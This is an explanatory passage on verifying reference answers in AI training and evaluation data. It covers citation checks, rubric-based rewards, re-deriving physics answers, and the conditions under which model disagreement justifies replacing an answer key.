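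The same method caught 81.4% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from research papers. The collection contained most of the relevant papers. Retrieval should therefore work better for reference answers that state one well-documented fact than for medical advice that depends on the patient.

Developers can also ask a model to cite its sources, but the citations need checking too. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) had GPT-5.5 suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 research papers without a search tool. They then looked for the references in four scholarly databases.

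| Result | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matched a real publication | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| No acceptable match | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Bibliographic details correct | 61.5% | 71.7% |

A missing match doesn't prove that the model invented a reference. A match shows only that the publication exists, and Mobini and colleagues didn't test whether the references supported any particular claim. A model could cite a real paper, with the right authors and year, that contradicts its answer, so someone still has to read the paper.

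### Lists of required points

No single phrase can stand for a scientific explanation, but a verifier can score one against a list of points it should contain. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues described Dr. SCI, a dataset of about a million science questions, of which 545,000 are open-ended. For each of these, OpenAI's o3 wrote 7 to 20 points, with an average of 14.5. It labelled them as essential, important or optional, or as pitfalls to avoid. During reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model judges each response point by point and separately compares its final answer with the reference answer. The reward is

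$$R=\frac{w_{\text{ans}}\,j_{\text{ans}}+\sum_i w_i\,j_i}{w_{\text{ans}}+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $j_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer matches and 0 if it doesn't, each $j_i$ is 1 or 0 for one point on the list, and the $w$ terms are weights.

Chen and colleagues argue that a response can't make up for a wrong final answer by satisfying other points, and they give the final answer a dominant weight. With this formula, that weight is enough only if it exceeds the total weight of the other points. If the final answer had a weight of 10 and the other points totaled 15 (invented figures), a response with a wrong answer that met every other point would score 0.6, while a response with the right answer that met none of them would score 0.4.

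They compared three kinds of reward by training the same model on 100,000 open-ended questions.

| Reward | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-Diamond without answer options |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| A model's verdict of right or wrong | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Required points only | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Required points and final answer | 50.8 | 23.6 |

A list of essential points catches omissions that comparing final answers would miss. A developer could also check the reference answer against the list and investigate if a point is missing. But the list leaves out anything its writer overlooked, and o3 sometimes had to solve the question itself to write one, so its mistakes could become requirements. The reward also still favours responses that match a wrong reference answer. The higher scores show that the lists are useful for training, but the points on them could still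 be wrong.

### Deriving the answer again

In an independent derivation, someone solves the problem without seeing the stored answer, and a reviewer compares the two answers. This can catch a misprint that appears in every copy of a book. It can't settle a question of fact, such as the density of a metal, and it is expensive when experts do the work, as they did for HLE-Verified.

When Zhao and colleagues revised PHYSICS in 2026, they had leading models do most of the checking. One model solved each problem, and the system saved its attempt before revealing the reference answer. A second model compared the attempt with the reference answer and corrected any error it could establish by derivation, and a third reviewed the outcome. If the disagreement was about an interpretation, a convention or an approximation, the original answer stayed.

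This audit corrected at least one reference answer in 245 of the final 1,034 problems, or 24%. The problems came from major textbooks and online resources, but the share of answers that were wrong in the textbooks themselves could be much lower. Physics undergraduates had written up the solutions, some corrections may only have added missing content, and each problem has 2.5 answers on average.

Zhao and colleagues then screened the audited answers with two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B.

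| Step | Reference answers |
|---|---:|
| Both models marked wrong | 301 |
| Both models gave the same answer | 168 |
| Derived again independently | 157 |
| Errors proposed | 8 |
| Errors confirmed by a second check | 6 |

Only about 4% of the 157 reference answers were wrong. In most other cases, the two models probably made the same mistake, although some questions may have been ambiguous and the judge may have failed to recognise some correct responses.

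The screen also missed errors. Zhao and colleagues later reviewed problems that all five leading models had got wrong, and removed another 75. Of these, 27 had an incorrect reference answer and another 27 had an ambiguous question or answer. Stronger models probably screen better because they make fewer mistakes.

### When to review and when to replace

*Beyond Accuracy*, an August 2026 study, screened statistics exams in a similar way, using 15 models to flag suspicious questions. This helped find two wrong reference answers in one high-school exam, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were difficult, depended on images or required a result from an earlier question that the models couldn't see. The study doesn't report how many questions were flagged, so its success rate can't be compared with the 4% in physics.

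Neither screen justifies replacing a key just because models disagree with it. Suppose models agree on a different answer from the key for a group of questions, each with one correct answer. Let $h$ be the share of these keys that are wrong, and $s$ the share of questions for which the models' answer is right. At first, a share $1-h$ of the labels is correct. After replacing them all with the models' answers, the share is $s$, so replacement helps only if

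$$s>1-h.$$

The models can be right only where the key is wrong, so $s$ can't be larger than $h$. Replacement can therefore help only if more than half of the flagged keys are wrong. If all the unconfirmed keys in the physics screen were right, $h$ was about 0.04, and replacing all 157 flagged keys would have corrected at most six answers while introducing errors into the other 151.

Human review can be worthwhile at a much lower $h$. At the rate in the physics screen, a reviewer would find one wrong key in about 26 flagged answers. If review is too expensive, the developer can drop the flagged questions, but this also removes many sound, difficult questions.

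$h$ also depends on how accurate the key was before the check, and the physics key had already been audited. If wrong keys had been ten times as common relative to right ones, and the models had behaved the same, the odds that a flagged key was wrong would have been 60 to 151 instead of 6 to 151. $h$ would then be about 28%, still too low for automatic replacement.

Developers can raise $h$ by looking for failures that are surprising for the models they use. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, tested eight models on graduate-level mathematics questions. They flagged questions that more models missed than their usual accuracy would predict, and questions on which many models gave the same wrong answer, then reviewed the flagged questions by hand. Agreement is less informative in their dataset because each question had only three options, so if six models are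 wrong, at least three must have chosen the same wrong option.

A divided vote is another reason to review an answer. In *WildSci* (2026), models voted on the labels for science questions, and two stronger Gemini models later answered a sample of the questions. The Gemini models agreed on an answer that differed from the label for about 1% of the questions with a unanimous vote and about 9% of those with only a majority.

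Agreement with the key can be misleading too. In its last round of checks, *Aryabhata 2* accepts a key if any of sixteen attempts matches it. On a question with four options, at least one of sixteen random guesses would match the key 99% of the time.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a person should therefore review the question. The developer should replace the key's answer only after one reviewer has derived a different answer without seeing the key or the models' answers, and a second reviewer has confirmed it. For a factual question, a reliable, current source can replace the derivation. The second check matters because two of the eight errors proposed in the physics screen were false alarms. If the reviewers can't agree, the question should stay out of training.
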